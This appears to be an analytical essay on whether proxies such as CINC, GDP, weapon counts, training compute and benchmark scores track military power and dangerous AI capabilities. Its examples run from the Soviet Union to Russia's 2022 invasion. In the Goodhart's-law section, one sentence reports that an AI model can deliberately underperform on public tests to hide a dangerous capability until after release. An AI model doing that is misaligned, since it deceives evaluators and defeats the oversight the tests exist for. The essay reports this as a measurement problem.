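# Do measurable proxies track military power and dangerous AI capabilities?

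## What a proxy is and how one can be tested

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure what they want to know about, which is called the target capability. Examples of target capabilities are winning a war and breaking into a defended network. In peacetime nobody can observe how well an army would fight, so governments count its tanks and measure its budget. Developers cannot let volunteers try to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help, so they ask the model biology questions and count the correct answers. Whether a proxy is a good enough guide to what a state or an AI model can do depends partly on statistics and partly on how the observer plans to use the answer.

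### From resources to outcomes

The problem is older in the study of international politics than in AI. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, separates three meanings of power. Power as resources means a stock of population, national income, raw materials and armed forces. Power as strategies means the relationships and processes through which one actor tries to influence another. Power as outcomes means getting one's way or, in the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, the ability of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

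Resource counts are popular because anyone can look them up and use them to rank very different countries on one scale. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), for example, averages a state's shares of six world totals. But it is often unclear which resources matter, or whether a state can use the ones it has. The RAND study therefore adds a conversion step, in which strategy, training, organisation and relations between soldiers and politicians determine how much fighting ability a state gets from its budgets, troops, bases and weapons. Tellis later wrote in *Assessing National Power in Asia* that material power is necessary but not sufficient for a state to get what it wants.

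Resources produce capability, which in turn affects outcomes. Tellis and colleagues wanted a template that would show intelligence analysts what produces power. They deliberately left the question of who prevails in a given dispute to a separate exercise, because the answer also depends on how much each side cares and how much risk its leaders will take. This separation is sensible, but it means that a good score on the template does not predict victory.

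For AI the chain has more links:

1. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.
2. A general capability score is one number that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, or more exactly a dataset paired with a scoring metric, the definition that Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, use.
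3. A score on a dangerous task comes from a narrower test, of hacking or virology for example.
4. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.
5. Harm is what follows if somebody uses that help in an attack.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift, the least familiar of these, as a ratio, $U = \text{HAI}/\text{H}$. HAI is the performance of people working with the model, and H is the performance of people who have only search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people can't do the task at all without the model, H is zero and U is infinite, which the paper treats as a separate warning sign. One weakness of the ratio is that going from 1% success to 5% gives the same U as going from 18% to 90%. The paper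 also calls for a third group, the model working alone, to show whether the people contributed anything.

There is plenty of evidence near the top of this chain but little near the bottom. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied, and found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. A general score therefore summarizes benchmark performance fairly well, but it is much less clear what that score implies about harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capability but not for risk itself. Their own risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Under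 this model, even an AI that writes perfect attack code adds almost no risk if its users don't want to attack anyone.

Small losses at each link add up quickly. Suppose each of the four links had a correlation of 0.8, which would be excellent, the relations were linear, and the errors at different links were unrelated. Training compute and harm would then correlate at $0.8^4$, or about 0.41, and compute would account for roughly a sixth of the variation in harm.

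### Checking a proxy against a criterion

Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how psychologists assess it. They give people a test, get an independent measure of the outcome (the criterion) for the same people, and compute the correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured later than the test, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. The test need not resemble the outcome. A worker's score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in whether the worker can manipulate blocks. Similarly, training compute could be a valid proxy for dangerous capabilities even though arithmetic is harmless.

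*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the predictive question for AI as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. For dangerous capabilities, there is often no outcome to check the score against. Major wars are rare, and Murray and colleagues find very little data on realised harm traceable to AI, although they add that the lack of recent biological attacks at least puts an upper bound on that risk.

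When no single criterion is good enough to test a measure against, Cronbach and Meehl suggested checking whether the measure behaves as theory predicts against many imperfect ones. They called this construct validity. Their example is the thermometer. People first took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then turned out to be more regular than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and physicists eventually worked out why. By then touch was no longer the standard. For a proxy for dangerous capability to become accepted in the same way, it would need a theory as well as readings.

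A more modest option is to test on safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in only if it predicts performance on similar tasks that researchers left out of the fitting, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.25. That threshold is low, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, and meeting it doesn't show that the stand-in also predicts performance on the dangerous task.

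Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on what people conclude from a test's score as well as on the test itself. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A test's label also doesn't establish what the test measures. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

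### Ranking, triggering, forecasting

Policymakers use proxies mainly for ranking, triggers and forecasting. For ranking, a proxy only has to put actors in the right order, even if it misstates every gap between them. A trigger is a value above which closer examination or a legal duty begins, as in laws that impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A proxy used this way only has to place each case on the right side of that value. Forecasting is the most demanding use, because it requires a size and often a date, and assumes that the relation between proxy and target will hold for cases nobody has seen yet. Vaccaro and colleagues, for example, propose using a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and reserving slow human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This works as long as coefficients estimated from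 old models also fit new ones.

A proxy can catch most dangerous models and still be wrong about most of the models it flags. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a trigger flags 30 models, of which 9 are dangerous and 21 are not.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 69 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trigger misses one dangerous model (a false negative) and flags 21 harmless ones (false positives). It works rather well as a filter, because examiners can set aside 70 models at a risk of 1 in 70 each and spend their time on the other 30. But it would be a terrible way to reach a verdict, since a regulator who banned all 30 flagged models would be wrong about 21 of them, or 70%. It also doesn't rank the 30.

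The 70% also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous and the trigger's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of flagged models would be harmless. So an accuracy figure from one population of models does not apply to another, even when the trigger is unchanged.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in studies of catastrophic misuse, a miss is worse than a false alarm, so they would design experiments to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Their argument supports using a trigger that goes off easily, followed by a careful second look. It does not support treating the trigger as proof, and it is weaker if the second look is so demanding that examiners start skipping it.

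Real measures can also detect a property without ranking models reliably. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten leading AI models. Eight tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A buyer could use one of these tests to learn that a model is biased in some respect, but would be unwise to use it to choose between two models.

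Conversely, a proxy can rank models usefully without predicting how much harm they will cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats the rates at which models refuse harmful requests as mainly useful for comparing models, because a 1% failure rate means something very different for a rare kind of request than for a common one.

### Range restriction

A proxy that separates weak actors from strong ones may be nearly useless among the strongest. Statisticians call this range restriction. In a classic demonstration from the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) reports the psychologist Robert Thorndike's finding that the combined aptitude score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18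 among the 136 applicants who would have passed the normal entry standard. For one test of physical coordination, the correlation fell from 0.40 to slightly below zero, so a study of only the qualified applicants would have made a useful test look useless.

The arithmetic is simple enough. When everyone in a group has a similar score, the differences in score shrink, while all the other things that affect the outcome vary about as much as before. If the relation is linear with even scatter, and the spread of scores falls to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

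$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a quarter of the original spread, $r'$ is about 0.32.

A weak correlation among leading models or great powers does not show that a proxy is worthless in general, because the same proxy may correlate strongly with its target across all models or all states. Even then, the strong correlation would not show that the proxy can reliably compare the top two. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives an example from a model leaderboard. After a statistical correction for noise, the overall order of models largely survived (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% remained there.

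Range restriction is also easy to blame when a test fails, so it is worth checking whether it is the cause. Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to see whether their bias tests had failed only because the leading models were so alike. Some tests became more self-consistent, with one rising from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between tests stayed at chance level, even among the weaker models alone. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things, in which case adding a wider range of models would not make them agree. However, the check did not include the two most consistent tests.

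### How a proxy and a capability come apart

Under range restriction, the relation between proxy and capability is intact, but the observer sees only a narrow part of it. Decoupling is a change after which the proxy and the capability no longer move together. It has four common causes.

Another input can replace the measured one. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of training compute, so they can reach an old level of capability with less compute. An input may also not be turned into capability, as when an army has tanks but its crews have never trained together. Or something else that is needed may be missing, as when good crews have no fuel or a novice has an excellent AI tutor but no laboratory.

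Substitution makes actors more capable than the count suggests, so a trigger starts to miss dangerous cases. Failed conversion and missing complements make actors less capable than the count suggests, so the trigger flags harmless cases. A regulator who mostly fears misses should therefore watch most closely for substitution. But an actor can acquire a missing complement later, and then its capability jumps while the count stays the same.

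The fourth cause is that people aim at the measure itself. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

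A proxy can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the most basic of which is noise. If a measure equals the true quantity plus a random error, selecting the highest scorers also selects for lucky errors. When both parts follow a bell curve and the error varies as much as the true quantity, an actor who scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in the true quantity. Selection can also reach extreme values where the old relation between the measure and the true quantity never held. An intervention can also break the causal link that made the measure informative, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

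In the remaining mechanism, other people with their own goals learn what the regulator measures and act on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, where it damages that goal. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

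People push a number up or down depending on which benefits them. High benchmark scores attract customers, which gives AI developers a reason to raise them. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real work. A legal duty that begins above a threshold gives the same developers a reason to stay just under it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a model itself can deliberately underperform in a public test, concealing a dangerous capability that surfaces after release.

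## National wealth and arms as predictors of who wins wars

Researchers can check measures of military power, unlike those of most dangerous AI capabilities, against two centuries of wars, most of which had a known winner. The side with more national income, troops or weapons has won about two thirds to four fifths of the time, well above chance. Scholars still disagree about which measure is best and why even the best one fails to predict the winner of so many wars.

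### CINC and GDP

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the dataset behind CINC, runs from 1816 to 2022. The six world totals are military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population, and a state's score for each year is its average share of them:

$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

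Here $x_{ik}$ is how much state $i$ has of component $k$. A state with a tenth of everything scores 0.1.

The weights are equal for simplicity, not estimated from the results of wars. One percent of the world's steel therefore counts as much as one percent of its soldiers, and city dwellers count twice. A state's score can also fall when new states enter the system, even if nothing has changed at home.

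Averaging six numbers gives little protection against a mistake in one of them. Version 3.01 of the dataset corrected a single entry out of 72,000, a typo that had put Russia's troops in 2000 at 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. The correction lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Since troops make up a sixth of the index, the typo must have inflated Russia's share of the world's soldiers by about 36 percentage points.

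The main alternative is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, some early researchers used GDP because it captures the capacity to build up military forces. A rich state can buy tanks, or convert its car factories to make them. The US Army grew from fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 to more than 8 million in 1945, so American GDP in 1939 was a much better guide to the country's wartime strength than its troop count.

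The chapter reports that the common measures of power all correlate strongly with each other, and that swapping one for another will rarely make a massive difference to a study. This is somewhat reassuring for research on all states, but much less so for comparisons of two great powers, because of the range restriction described earlier. For example, China has scored higher than the United States on CINC since the 1990s, when China's GDP was still a small fraction of US GDP.

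### Subtracting the costs

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that both measures mislead because they are gross. They count what a country has without deducting what it must spend to sustain itself. This spending includes production costs (the resources an economy uses up to make its output), welfare costs (food, health care and education) and security costs (policing the country and guarding its borders). A huge, poor country can have a large GDP and very little left over for a war.

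Nobody has a full set of national accounts for these costs going back to 1816, so Beckley uses a shortcut and multiplies GDP by GDP per head. With $Y$ for GDP and $N$ for population,

$$P = Y \times \frac{Y}{N} = \frac{Y^2}{N}$$

Suppose state A has a GDP of 200 and a population of 400, and state B has a GDP of 100 and a population of 50. A's GDP is twice B's, but its income per head is 0.5 and B's is 2. Multiplying GDP by income per head gives A a score of 200 × 0.5 = 100 and B a score of 100 × 2 = 200, so B now leads.

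This correction is harsher than the one in surplus domestic product, another measure the textbook chapter describes, which subtracts the cost of bare subsistence for the whole population from GDP. On that measure, A stays ahead of B unless subsistence costs more than about 0.29 per person, which is well over half of A's average income. So deciding to count net resources is not enough to determine who is stronger, because the answer also depends on how heavily the formula penalises population.

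Beckley's measure squares GDP, which also squares any error in it. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) says that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians updated their method, and that no serious scholar would conclude the country had become almost twice as powerful. On Beckley's measure, it would have become 3.6 times as powerful.

Beckley tested his measure on two-sided conflicts between 1816 and 2010 by asking how often the stronger side won.

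| Measure of strength | Stronger side won, 54 wars | Stronger side won, 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |

All three measures predict the winners of wars better than chance. Flipping a coin would get 37 or more of the 54 wars right, as GDP did, only about once in 200 tries. It is much less clear that Beckley's measure is better than the other two, because it was right about roughly 42 wars and they were right about 37 or 38, a difference of only four or five wars.

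A war helps show which of two measures is better only if they predict different winners. The evidence for Beckley's measure is strongest if it and GDP predicted different winners in just five wars and his measure was right in all five. Even then, if each measure were equally likely to be right in each war, one or the other would be right in all five one time in 16. If their predictions differed in more wars and his measure's net lead was still five, the evidence would be weaker.

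The disputes look better for him, with a gap of about 16 cases. A gap that size would be fairly hard to attribute to luck if the measures disagreed about 50 disputes (a 33–17 split), but it could plausibly be luck if they disagreed about 100 (58–42). The same rivals also tend to quarrel repeatedly, so the 276 disputes provide less independent evidence than 276 unrelated ones would.

The best support for his measure is probably the reasoning behind it and a few famous cases, such as Qing China losing both Opium Wars despite having a much larger economy than Britain.

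### Disputes that nobody wins

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, test how well the capability ratio, which compares two states' CINC scores, predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The ratio predicts how they end barely better than random guessing. This seems hard to reconcile with the 64% and 70% that Beckley reports for the same index.

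Draws explain most of the disagreement between Beckley's results and those of Carroll and Kenkel. Most militarized disputes end in stalemate, and Carroll and Kenkel forecast whether one side wins, the other wins, or neither does. Beckley's percentages can only come from disputes that somebody won, because no measure could have reached 64% if he had counted every stalemate as a miss.

In an invented set of 1,000 disputes, 850 end in stalemate and the stronger side wins 105 of the other 150. Someone who is told that a dispute had a winner can pick the stronger side and be right 70% of the time. But someone forecasting all 1,000 does best by predicting stalemate every time. They will be right 850 times, and knowing the capability ratio doesn't improve that score.

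Even when forecasters give probabilities instead of single guesses, the capability ratio improves their forecasts only slightly. Forecasts are often scored by log loss, a penalty that is larger the lower the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Without the ratio, the best forecast in this example gives each side a 7.5% chance of winning, and the average penalty is 0.527. With the ratio, the stronger side's chance becomes 10.5% and the weaker side's 4.5%, and the penalty falls to 0.514, an improvement of about 2%. On the 150 decided disputes alone, the improvement would be about 12%, still much less than "70% correct" suggests.

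The same proxy, on the same data, can predict 70% of winners when draws are left out and be barely better than guessing when they are counted. Neither way of scoring is wrong. A government that wants to know whether a threat will achieve anything should count draws, since a draw is the most likely result. A government that already expects a war to continue until one side wins can reasonably leave them out.

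Carroll and Kenkel also built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, by giving the underlying CINC data to machine-learning models and letting them find whatever combination best predicted results. The new score predicts outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. The six components evidently contain useful information that the equal-weighted average throws away. (Ten times very little can still leave a lot unexplained.)

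The choice of proxy also changed the finding of a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated it with their own score, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has most of the power. In 18 other studies that had used power as a control variable, the new score usually improved the fit, including on data held back from the fitting. However, a state's score can't be calculated by hand, and it is hard to see why a particular score is high.

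### Counting weapons instead

GDP and most of CINC's components measure resources that a state could turn into military power. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, thinks this is why they sometimes give implausible results, so his index counts weapons instead. It covers 1865 to 2019 and includes major naval, air and land weapons as well as nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The side with the higher score won about 80% of two-sided wars, compared with 75% for military spending and 69% for Beckley's measure.

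Beckley's measure scored 78% in his own test and 69% in Souva's. The two studies cover different periods and so different wars, which alone seems enough to shift a measure's score by nine points. Souva's measure leads plain military spending by only five points, so percentages from different articles are a poor basis for ranking these measures.

A better argument for counting weapons is Souva's example of Kuwait, which ranked above Iraq in 1990 on Beckley's measure. Iraq overran it that August in about two days. Kuwait had roughly an eighth of Iraq's population, and because the formula divides by population, it needed only about 35% of Iraq's GDP to match Iraq's score ($1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$). A country of two million people can field only so many soldiers, however much oil it sells. The formula doesn't account for this limit, because a larger population only lowers a country's score for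 a given GDP. Beckley's defenders could reply that his measure is about potential and that Kuwait had not bought enough arms, but more arms would not have removed the limit on soldiers.

Weapon counts have the opposite weakness. They would have made the United States look weak on land in 1939. They also count nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. It makes sense to use weapon counts for a war next month and wealth for a rivalry that will last twenty years.

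### How armies fight

Comparing states by these counts assumes that they get about the same fighting power out of the same resources. Some realists, the school of international relations that puts power at the centre of politics, hold that competition forces states to copy whatever works and eliminates those that don't. If so, the remaining states would use their weapons about equally well, and counting the weapons would be enough.

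Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that armies differ widely in how they use their troops and weapons, and that this difference decides battles. He calls the skilled way of fighting "the modern system". Small units spread out, move independently, and use cover and concealment, and some fire to pin the enemy down while others advance. Infantry, tanks and artillery support each other. Commanders defend in depth and hold reserves instead of lining everyone up at the front. In Kugler's summary, from a 2005 review of the book, the theory gives these methods as big a role as the size and technological sophistication of the forces.

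The theory also implies that as guns and missiles become deadlier, they devastate troops who stand in the open but do much less harm to troops who know how to hide and disperse. The same technology can therefore help one army and do little for another, so an analyst who counts only weapons can get the direction of an effect wrong.

In two of Biddle's cases, the amount of equipment did not predict whether an attack would break through. In March 1918 the German army, with hardly any tanks, broke through a front in France that had barely moved in three years. In July 1944 the British attacked a deep, prepared German defence in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks and control of the air, but failed to break through.

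His third case is the 1991 Gulf War. Biddle had calculated in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, that the coalition defeated the Iraqi army with only about 240 killed out of about 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Analysts knew a lot about how many tanks Iraq had, but Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, reports that the best forecast overestimated American losses by a factor of three and the next best by a factor of six, and that most were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

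Biddle's conclusion that the standard measures are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes is too strong, at least for the wars in Beckley's 2018 test. The measures may still leave out a large part of what decides those outcomes.

Beckley's 2010 article is mostly a reply to researchers who had attributed some armies' greater skill to democracy, Western culture, education, and good relations between soldiers and politicians. Beckley noticed that countries with these advantages also tend to be rich. If wealth makes armies skilful, democracy and education could appear to do so simply because they are more common in rich countries.

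He tested this on several hundred battles, the earliest from 1898 and the latest from 1987. Soldier for soldier, armies from richer economies regularly fought better than their opponents. Once he took development into account, culture and education no longer had a significant effect, and democracy seemed to make armies slightly worse. If he is right, an analyst does not need to observe skill directly, because income per head already captures much of it. This also gives a second reason for including GDP per head in his later formula, since it indicates how well a country's army is likely to fight as well as deducting the country's running costs.

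The finding is useful but inconclusive. Richer armies have both better equipment and better-trained soldiers, and a per-soldier result doesn't separate their effects. The same two armies also fight many battles in one war, so hundreds of battles amount to far fewer independent tests.

National income also changes too slowly to track an army's skill, which can collapse in a year or two. Leaders who fear a coup sometimes purge their officers, promote for loyalty, and stop units from talking to each other. Stalin purged tens of thousands of officers in 1937 and 1938. When the Red Army attacked Finland in late 1939, it took more than three months to beat a country with about a fiftieth of the Soviet population, and over 100,000 Soviet soldiers died. Soviet national income would not have predicted this difficulty, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised a similar puzzle.

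### Wars that never start, and wars one side cares about more

These percentages cover only wars that were fought, and states do not choose their wars at random. A government that expects to be crushed will usually give in before fighting starts. The wars that do occur tend to be those where the sides looked evenly matched, or where the weaker side had some advantage not included in the count.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 60 have one side that is far stronger and would win a war 95% of the time. In the other 40 the sides are close, and the stronger would win 60% of the time. If all 100 disputes led to war, the stronger side would win 81. If the weaker side instead backs down in 50 of the lopsided disputes, 50 wars remain, and the stronger side wins about 33 or 34 of them, or 67%. The proxy is as good as before, but it looks much worse because the dataset of wars leaves out most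 of the disputes in which it is most accurate.

*The Balance of Power and War* finds that pairs of states with a bigger imbalance of power are less likely to fight, but the effect is very small. When the analysis instead looks at which state in a pair starts the fight, it finds that stronger states start more of them. The author takes the two results as a warning that results depend heavily on how the analysis is set up.

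Selection is a good reason to think that CINC and GDP measure military power better than a 70% hit rate implies. But 70% or less is still the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to fight an opponent that has seen the same numbers and refuses to back down, because the disputes with an easily predicted winner have already been settled without war. As Beckley points out in his 2010 article, wars often begin because both sides think they can win with acceptable losses, and at least one of them is wrong.

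The measures in this section also don't capture resolve. The United States was far ahead of North Vietnam on all of them, but it lost about 58,000 soldiers and withdrew in 1973, and its ally South Vietnam fell in 1975. The Vietnamese communists lost many times more people and kept fighting because they cared more about the result. In a table of wars and winners, this war counts as a wrong prediction for every proxy.

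Kitchen thinks a country's failure to get its way does not prove that it lacked power. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Power is a capacity that makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. This seems right, but the argument is risky to rely on, because if an analyst may blame a lack of resolve whenever the stronger side loses, no result could ever count against the proxy.

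One solution is to choose a criterion that depends less on resolve. Beckley's 2010 test compares how well armies fought, soldier for soldier, in individual battles, which is closer to capability than which side finally gave up. American forces in Vietnam would do much better on that criterion. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, used similar measures during the war. He treated enemy body counts and kill ratios as key measures of progress, although they reflected fighting ability better than whether the United States was winning. Kitchen gives this as an example of how such numbers can distort both military behaviour and decisions.

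### Objections to any single number

Kitchen's own objection is broader than the Vietnam example. He calls the idea of one overall quantity of national power a category mistake, because power exists in a relationship, over a particular issue, and different kinds don't convert easily into each other. A country cannot turn aircraft carriers into influence over interest rates. Ships, steel and diplomats have no common unit, so whoever builds an index has to pick the weights, and then tends to judge the result by whether the ranking looks about right.

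He also objects to many of the components. Military spending, for example, measures inputs. Cost overruns, corruption and veterans' pensions raise it without adding to what an army can do, and it excludes weapons bought in earlier years. He proposes studying domains separately, working out how advantage arises in each, and using war games and other simulations to see what a state could do with its position.

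This argument is convincing for influence in general, but less so for who wins wars. If adding up tanks and ships were meaningless, Souva's index should not pick the winner four times out of five. Kitchen would reply that even measures of military power need to account for the kind of fighting expected, and he has a point, since a large navy is worth little against a landlocked enemy. But he accepts that aggregate measures are a useful baseline for building theories. Analysts should use them the same way, starting from the fact that the side with more weapons usually wins and then asking about the terrain, the generals and what each side wants.

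### The Soviet Union in the 1970s

In the late 1970s the choice of index made an enormous difference to estimates of Soviet power.

| Measure | Soviet Union as a share of the United States, late 1970s |
|---|---|
| Cline's index (1977) | about 200% |
| CINC | above 100% |
| GDP | roughly 40–60% |
| GDP × GDP per head | roughly 14–31% |

Ray Cline, a former head of analysis at the CIA, tried to include resolve in the formula. He added up scores for population and territory, economic strength and military strength, then multiplied the sum by a rating for strategy and national will. This rating can outweigh the material data. Two states that both have a material score of 400 end up with 480 and 280 if their ratings are 1.2 and 0.7. Cline was writing just after the American withdrawal from Vietnam and rated Soviet strategy and will well above American, so much of the Soviet lead came from his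 own judgement.

CINC ranked the Soviet Union ahead because the country had more people and soldiers, and by 1980 was making almost 50% more steel. The index doesn't measure how well a country uses its steel.

The last two rows depend on Western estimates of Soviet output, which varied widely. The Soviet population was about 1.17 times the American one. If Soviet GDP was 60% of the American figure, Beckley's measure puts Soviet power at $0.6^2/1.17$, or about 31%, of American power. If it was 40%, the result is 14%. Because the measure squares GDP, GDP estimates that differ by a factor of 1.5 produce power estimates that differ by a factor of more than two.

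The Soviet collapse in 1991 is good evidence that the country could not afford its rivalry with the United States, the kind of weakness Beckley's measure is supposed to detect. But it does not prove the lower rows of the table right, because the two countries never fought the war in Europe that both prepared for, and nobody knows who would have won it. A NATO general worried about the first two weeks of an invasion had good reason to count Soviet divisions and ignore Soviet income per head. For deterring an attack, the Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear warheads mattered more than anything in the table.

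The CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending show another way a proxy can go wrong. The defence budget that the Soviet government published was not credible, so the agency calculated its own figures. Analysts counted Soviet missiles, tanks, troops and ships, estimated the cost of each in roubles, and added these up. They divided the total by Soviet national output to get the defence burden, the share of the economy that went to the military.

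In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8% of output to 11–13%. Almost all of the change came from new information about prices, and hardly any from the count of forces. The same forces had cost more than the agency thought, and it concluded in its report that Soviet defence industries were far less efficient than it had believed.

Many people in Washington took the new figure for Soviet military spending as evidence of a bigger threat. They were mistaken about Soviet forces, because paying twice as much for the same tank does not make it better. The figure was more reasonable evidence of Soviet intentions, since leaders who spend 12% of their economy on the military are showing more determination than leaders who spend 7%. The higher burden made the Soviet Union look both poorer and more committed, and there was no way to judge from the figure alone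 which mattered more.

The agency also published estimates in dollars, based on what it would cost the United States to field the Soviet forces. It valued Soviet conscripts, who earned almost nothing, at US military wages, so its estimates of Soviet defence spending rose whenever Congress raised American soldiers' pay.

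## Russia's army before and after February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested military counts in a way the Cold War never had. Western analysts knew roughly how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft each side had, and many expected Russia to win within days or weeks, but a month after the invasion the Russian army was retreating from Kyiv.

### The counts and the forecasts

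The standard source for such counts is the *Military Balance*, an annual inventory by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The troop and aircraft figures below come from *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), a study of the failed forecasts. The number of Russian tanks comes from the U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses*, and the tank ratio from The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024).

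| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Reservists | 2 million | 900,000 | 2.2 |
| Operational tanks | 2,800–3,330 | about a quarter as many | 4 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 |

Cohen and O'Brien put Russian military spending at $150–180 billion a year, about 4% of GDP. That figure must already be adjusted for Russia's low prices, because 4% of GDP at market exchange rates was only about $70 billion. Ukraine spent roughly $6 billion at those rates, so Russia outspent it by more than ten to one.

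These ratios shaped the forecasts. Cohen and O'Brien quote a news report that Ukraine was outmatched on "nearly every battlefield metric". General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Some analysts expected Russia to overrun the Ukrainian army in weeks, and one thought it could devastate Ukrainian forces in the east within 30 to 40 minutes. Forecasters also cited Russia's military reforms since 2008, its new aircraft and its pilots' experience in Syria. Some forecasters disagreed, including O'Brien. The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"* (2026) quotes a January 2022 article in which he warned that an invasion would strain Russia's military more than anything since the Cold War.

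Analysts who relied on troop counts had reason to be more cautious, even without any insight into morale. National totals included forces that were never going to fight each other. Russia had about 175,000 troops near the border in late 2021, and Ukraine's army, without its navy and air force, had about 150,000. Merkx (2023), in *Russia’s War in Ukraine*, gives two old rules of thumb, that a frontal assault needs three attackers per defender and that an occupation needs 20 soldiers per 1,000 civilians. Russia's border force fell far short of both. Ukraine had about 41 million people, so an occupier would have needed some 820,000 soldiers, nearly all of Russia's active force. Neither rule is very reliable. The historian Hew Strachan, in his prologue to Cohen and O'Brien's study, calls the 3:1 rule profoundly misleading, since few commanders have ever had such an advantage.

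### The first month

Russia planned to complete the active phase of the invasion in ten days and occupy Ukraine by August, according to Militarnyi's *The London-based Royal United Services Institute named the lessons of the Russian-Ukrainian war*. Airborne troops were to land near Kyiv while columns from the north surrounded the city and removed the government. Kofman's *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics* describes the plan as an attempt to repeat the 2014 seizure of Crimea on a much larger scale. Riot police and national guards led some of the columns because they expected to keep order in cities without having to fight for them.

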